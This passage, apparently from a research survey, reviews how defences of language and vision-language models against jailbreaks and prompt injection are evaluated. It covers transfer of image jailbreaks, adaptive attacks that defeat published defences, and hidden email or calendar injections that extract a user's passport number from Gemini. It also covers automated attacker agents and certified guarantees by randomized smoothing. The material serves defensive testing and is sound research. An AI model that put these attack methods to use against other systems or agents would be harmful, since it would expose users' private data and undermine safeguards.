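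Three of the six attacks fine-tuned the model on a small number of examples, two using biology papers and one using unrelated text. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two attacks that used biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the people building the defences had not seen, on 60 of the 65 versions. Extra access therefore usually gave a pessimistic estimate, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The 65 versions all came from one model, and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent tests.

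The estimates were sometimes extremely pessimistic. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

| Removal method | No attack | Best input attack | Best attack on weights or internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |

RMU resisted the more powerful attacks better than representation rerouting did, but was weaker against input attacks. A developer who ranked the two by the pessimistic estimate from the more powerful attacks would therefore choose RMU, even though it protects less well against users who can only enter text.

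An optimised image is more like an attack on internal vectors than like fine-tuning, because it changes the vectors that reach the language model and leaves the weights alone. In Che and colleagues' tests, attacks on internal vectors tended to succeed on the same model versions as input attacks, so they helped predict which versions were vulnerable. But the researchers recommend only fine-tuning as a conservative estimate, so the evidence that an image attack will be at least as strong as a future text attack is less direct than the evidence for fine-tuning.

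### Images that jailbreak one model but not another

A white-box image attack represents the real threat more closely if attackers can build images on an open model and use them on a closed one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested whether such attacks transfer between models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open VLMs. Many of the models differed in only one or two respects, such as the image encoder, the language model or the training data, so they could study which similarities affect transfer.

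The researchers optimised each image to make a model give harmful help on a whole set of requests, then tried it on other models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were. With white-box access, the researchers jailbroke every model they attacked, and safety training did not noticeably slow the attacks. An image built on one of 30 models had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers built images on three groups of eight models, each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

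Transfer appeared only between models that were almost the same.

| Target's relation to the attacked model or models | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same model | Score of about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
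| Same starting weights, but connector trained separately first | No transfer |
| One of nine highly similar models, image built on the other eight | Near-maximum score, except for the model whose connector was trained first |

The exception resisted even images built on all eight of its close relatives. Its resistance came from a difference in training order and had nothing to do with safety. The researchers had no precise definition of "highly similar", so developers cannot use these results to calculate how different a model must be to resist transfer.

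### Two explanations for the lack of transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too many degrees of freedom. They estimate that an attacker can choose from at most about 10¹⁰⁰ texts in a typical text attack, but from about 10¹⁸⁹³⁹¹⁷ images at the size they used, 512 × 512 pixels. Groups of eight models were no harder to jailbreak than single models, which fits this explanation.

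An example with invented figures shows why the number of possible inputs could matter. Suppose that one text in 10²⁰ jailbreaks a given model, and that different models' weaknesses are unrelated. One text in 10¹⁶⁰ would then jailbreak all eight models in a group, so a set of 10¹⁰⁰ texts would almost certainly contain none. If an attacker finds such a text, the models probably share a weakness, and other models may share it too. Now suppose that one image in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ jailbreaks a given model. One in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ would jailbreak all eight by coincidence, which still leaves more than 10¹⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ images. An image that works on eight models therefore may not exploit any weakness that a ninth model shares.

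Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that an image acts on a VLM's language model much like a direct change to its internal vectors, and that these vectors differ from model to model even when the models behave alike. In their mathematical example, one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector and w is a set of weights. A second network has internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw. The matrix Q cancels out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both. But adding a change δ to the internal vector alters the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

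$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where H is the length of the vector. For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments support the general idea. Gupta and colleagues built text jailbreaks on pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so text jailbreaks could transfer between the same kind of models where image jailbreaks had failed. Changes to the vectors after the connector also transferred. They conclude that the connector prevents image jailbreaks from transferring, which would explain why the model with a separately trained connector resisted them so well.

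Both explanations could be partly right, and neither implies that VLMs are safe from transferred images. If the first is correct, an attacker might succeed by searching a more restricted set of images. If the second is correct, transfer might become easier as models' internal vectors become more alike.

### How long a failed search stays informative

Schaeffer and colleagues say that transfer attacks may exist, and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. Their search was still much more informative than a single failed attack. The images worked on the models they were built on, so the optimisation was effective. Attacks also transferred between near-identical models, so the test could detect transfer. The results therefore show that this kind of attack rarely transfers between these models unless they are very similar. Carlini and colleagues had known examples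 with which to check their search for text attacks, but Schaeffer and colleagues had none for images, so they could not rule out that a transferable image exists.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report images that jailbreak VLMs other than the one they were built on. ICLR published this result only a year after Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. The earlier measurements are still correct, but a developer who had taken them to mean that closed models were safe from transferred images would have been wrong by then.

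An image that jailbreaks a fixed version of a model will continue to do so, but a failed search covers only the methods, models and budget that the researchers used, so it becomes less informative as methods improve. The bound L_N(f) stays the same while attackers get closer to it. This is the main reason to prefer the white-box result when a defence has to last for years. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the white-box attacks had already broken every model, so the results left room for better transfer attacks.

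### When the stand-in is too pessimistic

Jain and colleagues note that an attacker who cannot see a closed model's weights has to rely on transfer or repeated queries. A white-box test, which assumes access to the weights, may therefore greatly overstate the present risk. If every defence fails the test, pass-or-fail results cannot help a developer choose between them, but the size of the change needed to break each model, which Carlini and colleagues reported, can still reveal differences.

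If a closed VLM is a fine-tuned version of an open model, the white-box estimate may be close to the real risk, because attackers can download the original and their attacks may transfer. Many developers build products this way. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal vectors transferred consistently between 13 fine-tuned versions of one text model, whose vectors were almost parallel. The vectors of independently developed models pointed in almost unrelated directions, although some pairs were very similar on a second measure, which compares overall structure.

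The estimate also depends on what counts as success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered photographs to try to make a VLM include an attacker's chosen message in its answer to an innocent user. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the alteration. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but content related to the message appeared in only 0.756% (50 pairs), and the exact message appeared in two pairs. A tester who counted every changed answer as a successful prompt injection would overstate the attack's success rate almost 90-fold.

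The models behind the 66.4% average also differed sharply. BLIP-2 gave the same answer in all 2,205 of its pairs, while each of the others gave a different answer in at least 99% of theirs. The low injection rate is not an upper limit, because Liu and Lao did not optimise each photograph directly against the model. Carlini and colleagues optimised their images directly and obtained the chosen words every time.

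### When it is not pessimistic enough

Pixel optimisation does not cover attacks that work through meaning. If there is no cap on pixel changes, N(x) contains every possible image, including a harmful request in plain letters or a forged authorisation document. But an optimiser usually finds patterns that mean nothing to a person, so it explores only a small part of that set. If a hardened encoder stops these patterns but not text written in the image, an estimate meant to be pessimistic will be far too low.

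Multi-turn attacks did far better than direct text requests in the *MUSE* tests by Wang and colleagues, and they require no access to the model's weights. If the tester varies only one image, N(x) does not include these attacks. A stand-in for them would need more attempts, more turns and more knowledge of the defence than a real attacker is likely to have, which would make it similar to an adaptive attack on the finished design.

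## Attacking a defence after its design is fixed

Real attackers can often study a defence before they attack it. Tests on withheld attacks leave this out, because the people who devised those attacks were not trying to beat that particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that every evaluation of a defence should include an adaptive attack, which they define as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and staying within the threat model.

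An adaptive test comes closest to testing a defence against future attacks because the tester designs the attack after the defence is fixed, just as future attackers will choose their methods after it is in use. In both cases, the developer cannot tune the defence to the attack in advance. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which researchers use only at the end. If the developer changes the defence in response to the attack, the tester has to design a new attack against the new version.

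As with stand-in attacks, a failure to break the defence is reassuring only if the tester could have broken a weak one.

### Defences that had already passed their own tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. Each was said, without proof, to resist small pixel changes by an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the output. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the threat model set in each defence's paper.

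One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had said that an attack covering many of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences against adversarial examples included an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defences to illustrate different ideas and circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques. Some of the defences' developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had optimised a quantity that was a poor measure of the attack's success,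 so even a perfect search would have failed.

The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They claimed that the original evaluations had not shown the underlying techniques to work, not that the techniques were worthless. A developer's report that an adaptive attack failed is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also explains what the attack targeted and why it should have succeeded against a vulnerable defence.

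### Combining results for each input

A tester who runs several attacks should count the defence as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on requests 1 to 4 out of 10, and another on requests 5 to 8. Each attack's success rate is 40%, and so is their average, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80% of the requests. If both attacks had succeeded on the same four requests, the combined rate would be 40%. The separate rates are the same in both cases, so the tester has to keep each attack's result for every input.

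Let A be the set of attacks, n the number of inputs, and s_a(x) equal to 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{a \in A} s_a(x) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The left side is the combined rate, and the right side is the rate of the best single attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for each image in this way. The combined rate is still only a lower bound on the true worst case for the tested inputs.

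Combining many attempts also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, then 100 attempts on each input will produce an apparent success on 63% of inputs even if every attempt fails. Testers therefore need to check apparent successes by hand, particularly when an automated attacker optimises the judge's score.

### Twelve defences for text models

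Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied adaptive testing to 12 defences for language models. All 12 protect text-only systems against jailbreaks or prompt injections, and they fall into four classes:

| Class | Defences | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add instructions or markers to the prompt |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Fine-tune the model on examples of attacks |
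| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Run a separate detector |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about |

The attackers were three kinds of automated optimiser and more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes. Each automated attacker generated an input, then used the defended system's response to improve the next one. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked all the successful ones by hand.

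Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates of more than 90% against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. For example, the rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% on fixed attacks to 96% under adaptive search. Circuit Breakers failed on every harmful request in the test.

The next table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email while attackers try to redirect them. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is a search limited to 800 attempts per scenario.

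| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
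| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested a defence only on that model could have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. It also revealed differences between defences that the fixed attack could not, since Spotlighting and PIGuard gave some protection against it while MELON gave very little.

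The study also gives a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time on a different, hidden request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this mechanism and 95% of the time with full information.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent fix its plan before reading any untrusted material. Attacks on such a design are bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios, although the design limits what the agent can do. The study's results therefore do not show that every kind of defence against prompt injection fails.

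### People and automated search

Human participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

The comparison is not quite even, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and one success by anyone counted, whereas the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. On the other hand, the participants did not know which defences they might be facing. They could adapt to the agent's behaviour but not to the design, so fully informed people might have needed fewer attempts.

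The contest also shows that how well a defence appears to work depends on how attacks are counted. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON looks very effective when measured per attempt, but it failed by the stricter standard of whether anyone got through.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions when it tested its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which text hidden in an email or calendar entry is meant to make Gemini send the user's private information to the attacker. The researchers first tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 with three automated attacks, building each attack once against the undefended model and once against the defended model.

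The adaptive version did at least as well as the attack built against the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, probably because the defended model gave the optimiser less useful feedback. This is another reason to run both kinds of attack and combine the results for each input.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful injections paired with safe responses. The table compares the fine-tuned model with an undefended Gemini 2.0. In the last three rows, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unseen conversations in which a single injected text extracted the user's passport number.

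| Attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks built against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New attacks through email, strongest method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New attacks through the calendar, strongest method | 100% | 94.6% |
| New attacks through the calendar, random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

Fine-tuning seemed to have removed about four-fifths of the risk when tested with the old attacks, but new attacks built against Gemini 2.5 showed that it had removed almost none in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference between those two scenarios. If the researchers had tried only the method in the last row, its zero would have been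 just as misleading as the 18%.

Shi and colleagues tested the models without the additional safeguards that Google uses in its products. When they added an instruction not to reveal private information, the strongest attack's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. They caution that the instruction may work less well against attacks more complex than those in their test, where the attacker needs only one extra action. It could also stop the agent from sharing information that the user wants shared.

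### One round or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML 2026, measured what an attacker gains from further attempts. A language model attacked text-based agents in 21 scenarios, observing each response before choosing its next attack. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% after one round and between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15.

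These figures alone do not show how much of the increase comes from adaptation. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would, without adapting, succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts 14% of the time. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a tester would have to compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 attempts chosen in advance.

Three language models used as attackers found, between them, up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Averages over scenarios hid important weaknesses. The overall attack success rate was 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, but in one scenario it was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. Each model faced only about 15 attacks per scenario, so the 95% confidence intervals in that scenario are wide (36–80% and 1–30%), but they do not overlap.

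### Adaptive tests of vision-language models

There is much less evidence for VLMs. The broadest test comes from *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an automated agent that attacks VLMs through both text and images. The agent can choose from 17 attack strategies, combine them, and revise an attack after seeing the model's reply, for up to 30 turns. It also records successful attacks by type of risk and strategy to keep its attacks varied.

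On 60 harmful requests, Claude 4 Sonnet had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.7% under FigStep and 93.3% under ARMS. GPT-4o had 1.7% and 93.1%. The ASR here is the average harmfulness score that a judge model gave the replies, not the share of requests that succeeded. FigStep is a weak comparison for these models, since X-Teaming, an existing multi-turn text attack, scored 57.7% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 86.5% on GPT-4o.

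Chen and colleagues also calculated a worst case for each request by trying every strategy separately on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and keeping the highest score. The result was 84.0%, compared with 95.2% for ARMS. Combining and revising strategies evidently exposed weaknesses that using them separately did not, although ARMS may also have scored higher because it made more attempts.

The researchers also used ARMS to re-test safety training. They fine-tuned InternVL3-38B, an open VLM, on harmless examples mixed with one of two safety datasets, either JailbreakV, an existing collection of jailbreaks, or ARMS-Bench, which consists of successful attacks found by ARMS. SI-Attack, a published attack, shuffles text and images.

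| Training of InternVL3-38B | ASR, SI-Attack | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.7% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Harmless examples only | 66.5% | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| With JailbreakV | 20.6% | 86.5% | 98.0% |
| With ARMS-Bench | 0.0% | 17.3% | 69.6% |

Training on JailbreakV prevented most of the harm from SI-Attack but none from ARMS. Training on ARMS-Bench worked better against ARMS, but its examples came from the same attacker that then tested the model, so 69.6% may understate what a different adaptive attacker could achieve. ARMS also adapts only to the model's replies. An attacker who knew how the model had been trained would be closer to the one Athalye and colleagues describe.

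CLIPure's own developers have re-tested it in unusually frank terms. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) proposed the defence in *CLIPure* to protect CLIP when it classifies images. It adjusts the image's internal vector to undo the effect of small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the paper reported 91.1% accuracy under a strong white-box attack.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues explain that a software setting had stopped the attack from correctly calculating how pixels affected the defended model. One version of CLIPure kept only 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a black-box attack that did not need this calculation. The other version kept nearly 60% on average over 13 datasets under the same kind of attack, but 0.1% when the researchers replaced the faulty calculation with an approximation. The paper's abstract still gives the original results.

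The original results already contained a warning sign. On a dataset of car photographs, the second version appeared slightly more accurate when the attacker could make larger pixel changes. This should not happen with an effective attack, since a larger limit includes everything the smaller one allows. Athalye and colleagues had listed this sign in 2018, along with black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones. Developers can look for both before anyone designs a new attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which proposes another defence for CLIP, notes that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier defences that act only when the model is in use.

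CLIPure protects an image classifier, so its failure is not direct evidence about jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues report scores for three VLM jailbreak defences, AdaShield, CIDER and JailGuard, but these scores come from published attacks that were not adapted to each defence.

Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks against jailbreak and injection defences is about text. All 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues are text-only, and the Gemini tests used mostly text. The older studies by Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues involved images, but tested defences for classifiers, not defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The failures of text defences still matter for VLMs, because adding images gives the attacker more options and removes none. But a defence that survives adaptive text attacks may fail when the attacker can use an image.

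### Is the attacker too strong?

Adaptive tests often assume an attacker with ample computing power and detailed knowledge, and many real attackers have neither. Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with encryption, but not if it would take a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. Athalye and colleagues likewise don't count a defence as secure if it only lengthens an attack from one second to ten.

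*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes cleaning images before a VLM processes them. The paper includes a white-box adaptive test, but attributes part of the defence's resistance to the very long computing time an adaptive attack would need. That protection could disappear if someone finds a faster approximation, as happened to several defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

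The successful attacks also required few resources. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The objection is stronger when it concerns access. Nasr and colleagues let their search use the detectors' confidence scores, which a deployed service could hide. A service could also block an account after repeated suspicious requests. These limits belong in the threat model if the operator can enforce them, but an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system avoids both.

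### Can a defence that fails still be useful?

A defence that fails an adaptive test may still stop many attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, and they consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. In the Gemini tests, fine-tuning and the added instruction together reduced the ASR to 6.2%. If an attacker sent the same injection to 1,000 users whose conversations resembled those in the test, about 62 would lose private information, compared with about 946 with fine-tuning alone.

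A partly effective defence helps less when the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, as in many jailbreaks. Its benefit also has to outweigh any loss of usefulness. PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. A developer can reasonably deploy such a defence, provided they claim only the partial protection it gives.

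### Does the test come too late?

An adaptive test needs a finished design, and by then a serious flaw may take a lot of work to fix. Developers can reduce this problem by attacking each version as they build it. Google continuously runs automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, since they often know best where the weaknesses are.

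Automation could greatly reduce the effort of repeated testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) trains a VLM to become better at attacking, instead of only refining individual inputs. Such tools weaken the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, people succeeded where the automated search failed in 31% of all shared scenarios, which suggests that automated testing was not yet enough on its own in 2025.

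The final test still needs new attacks on the finished design, preferably from people who did not help build it. This delays the release, but the testing happens before outside attackers can study the defence.

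## Guarantees that need no list of attacks

A certified guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it holds for every input in N(x), the set of inputs that the threat model permits, no matter how an attacker finds that input. Researchers can usually prove such a guarantee only when N(x) is quite small.

### Randomized smoothing

The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work on VLMs builds on. For an image classifier, their procedure has four steps:

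1. Add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let the classifier label the noisy copy.
2. Do this for 100 copies to find the most common label, then for 100,000 new copies to count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that get this label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
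4. If p is above 1/2, return the label and the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The radius limits the size of the attacker's change δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes, given only p. Its share of the vote after the change is

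$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The guarantee applies to the vote, so an operator who runs the original classifier once per image gets no protection from it. It also ensures only that the label will stay the same, not that the label is correct. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled 67% of images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. For 49% of images, the label was correct and provably stayed the same within a radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

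### How far the radius reaches

If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, with colour values from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, each can change by only 0.32/√150,528, or about 0.0008, which is about 0.2 levels on a 0–255 scale. The attacker could instead change a single value by about 82 levels.

For comparison, suppose the attacker writes a sentence in black on a white part of the image, covering 2,000 pixels. This changes 6,000 colour values by 1 each, so the size of the change is √6,000, or about 77.

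| Change to the image | Size | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit | 0.32 | 1 |
| 8/255 on every colour value | 12 | 38 |
| Sentence covering 2,000 pixels | 77 | 240 |

The certificate therefore falls far short of even the usual cap for pixel attacks. More votes would not raise it enough, because 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. Covering the sentence would require a σ of about 20, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and no model could recognise anything through that much noise.

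### Limiting how much of the input changes

A proof can also assume a limit on how many parts of the input the attacker changes, but not on the size of each change. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that take several types of input. The method randomly keeps a few elements of each type, such as pixels or audio frames, classifies the input from those alone, and repeats this many times to get a vote. If the attacker changed only a few elements, most of the samples contain none of the changed ones.

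Let π be the probability that a sample contains no changed element. Apart from small rounding terms, MMCert guarantees the winning label if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-\pi),$$

where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. In one experiment, MMCert recognised emotions from 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each type, π is about 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert guaranteed correct answers on more than 40% of the test inputs at this limit, while an earlier method that sampled both types together guaranteed none. With ten changed frames of each type, the required lead is 93 points, and MMCert's figure also fell to zero.

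This kind of limit could in principle cover text drawn on an image, since turning a pixel black counts the same as altering it slightly. But if 2,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels may change, π is above 1/2 only when the model is given at most 17 pixels at a time. Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on emotion recognition and on finding the road in driving scenes, not on models that generate text.

*CertVLA* (2026) considers only changes confined to a visible patch in the scene. It protects robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are VLMs that output movements. The defence uses masks, and its certificate depends on whether they cover the patch, not on what the patch shows. One model completed 94% of simulated tasks with every step certified. With a real patch, the robot did so in 30% of trials, which was half of the trials in which it succeeded. A step counts as certified only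 if it falls within a region calibrated beforehand, so the guarantee also depends on that calibration.

### Certifying a VLM's answers

A VLM's answers are harder to certify than labels, because two refusals with different wording would count as different votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful. The method keeps the prompt fixed, adds noise to the image and takes the vote on the judge's labels. If "harmless" wins, the radius formula applies as before.

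They tested LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 on harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues' study of image jailbreaks. With 10,000 noisy copies, the average radius was similar to the radii of image classifiers, so it is also far too small to cover drawn text. A hundred copies gave about half that radius and took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, while a thousand took about 38 seconds. One of the prompts could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy copies.

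The judge can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of answers, and q is the lower bound on the share it calls harmless, then the bound on the share that really are harmless is

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Seferis and colleagues conclude that ignoring the judge's mistakes is safe when ε is below 1/2, because p is then at least as large as q whenever q is above 1/2. This holds only if the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If it passes 30% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, then for q = 0.9 the true share p is only about 0.86, and the radius should be 0.53 instead of 0.64. Even with a perfect judge, a p of 0.9 allows one answer in ten to be harmful, so the service would have to show the user an answer from the harmless group.

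Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify only the image encoder in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They average the encoder's output over noisy copies of the image and prove that, for changes to the image within a certain radius, this average keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original output. They also add small trained networks that make the encoder less sensitive to noise, which raised the average radius for CLIP from 0.12 to 0.27 at a noise level of σ = 0.25. The largest average radius was 0.51, for the SigLIP 2 encoder at σ = 0.5. A cosine similarity of 0.5 still allows the output to rotate by 60 degrees, and the proof does not cover what the language model does with that output. Xia and colleagues consider certifying the whole model to require too much computation. Jain and colleagues likewise regard certification as best suited to single components that process images.

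### Certifying text and image together

Attackers can change the prompt as well as the image. An image change and a prompt change that are each too small to alter the result alone can alter it together, so separate guarantees are not enough. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore add noise to both and prove a single bound in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They apply it to LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. The certificate shows that an attacker cannot get an unsafe pair labelled safe by slightly changing the image and adding a few tokens to the end of the text.

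The tests used 400 memes that the filter classified as unsafe only when given the text and image together. On the 100 that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the average certified limit was about three added tokens. The average certified image radius was 3.76 with one added token. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average limit fell to 0.33 tokens. By comparison, the text attacks in Carlini and colleagues' chatbot tests could change up to 30 tokens. Certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 processor. An MMCert-style vote certified none of these memes, probably because small samples of text and image rarely kept the combination that made them unsafe.

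The image radius is much larger than in the earlier studies mainly because the filter doesn't need a majority to flag an input. For changes to the image alone, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where τ is the share of "unsafe" votes above which the filter flags the input. Delattre and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, or about one vote in 22,000. With σ = 1 and p = 0.5, this gives a radius of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give zero. A filter this sensitive might flag many harmless inputs too, and Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate. The certificate also starts from a pair that the filter already flags, so it offers nothing for dangerous requests that the filter misses without any attack.

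### What the Retention Score proves

Li, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Retention Score*, estimate a safety margin without attacking the model. For images, they use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make variations of a picture. They give each variation to the VLM along with a set of prompts, and a judge estimates the probability that each answer is toxic. The score for one answer is

$$g = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max(M_{nt} - M_t,\,0),$$

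where M_nt and M_t are the judge's probabilities for "not toxic" and "toxic", and π is the usual constant. The Retention Score is the average of g over all variations and prompts. If one answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.4 and 0.6, their scores are 1.00 and 0, and the average is 0.50. The highest possible score is about 1.25.

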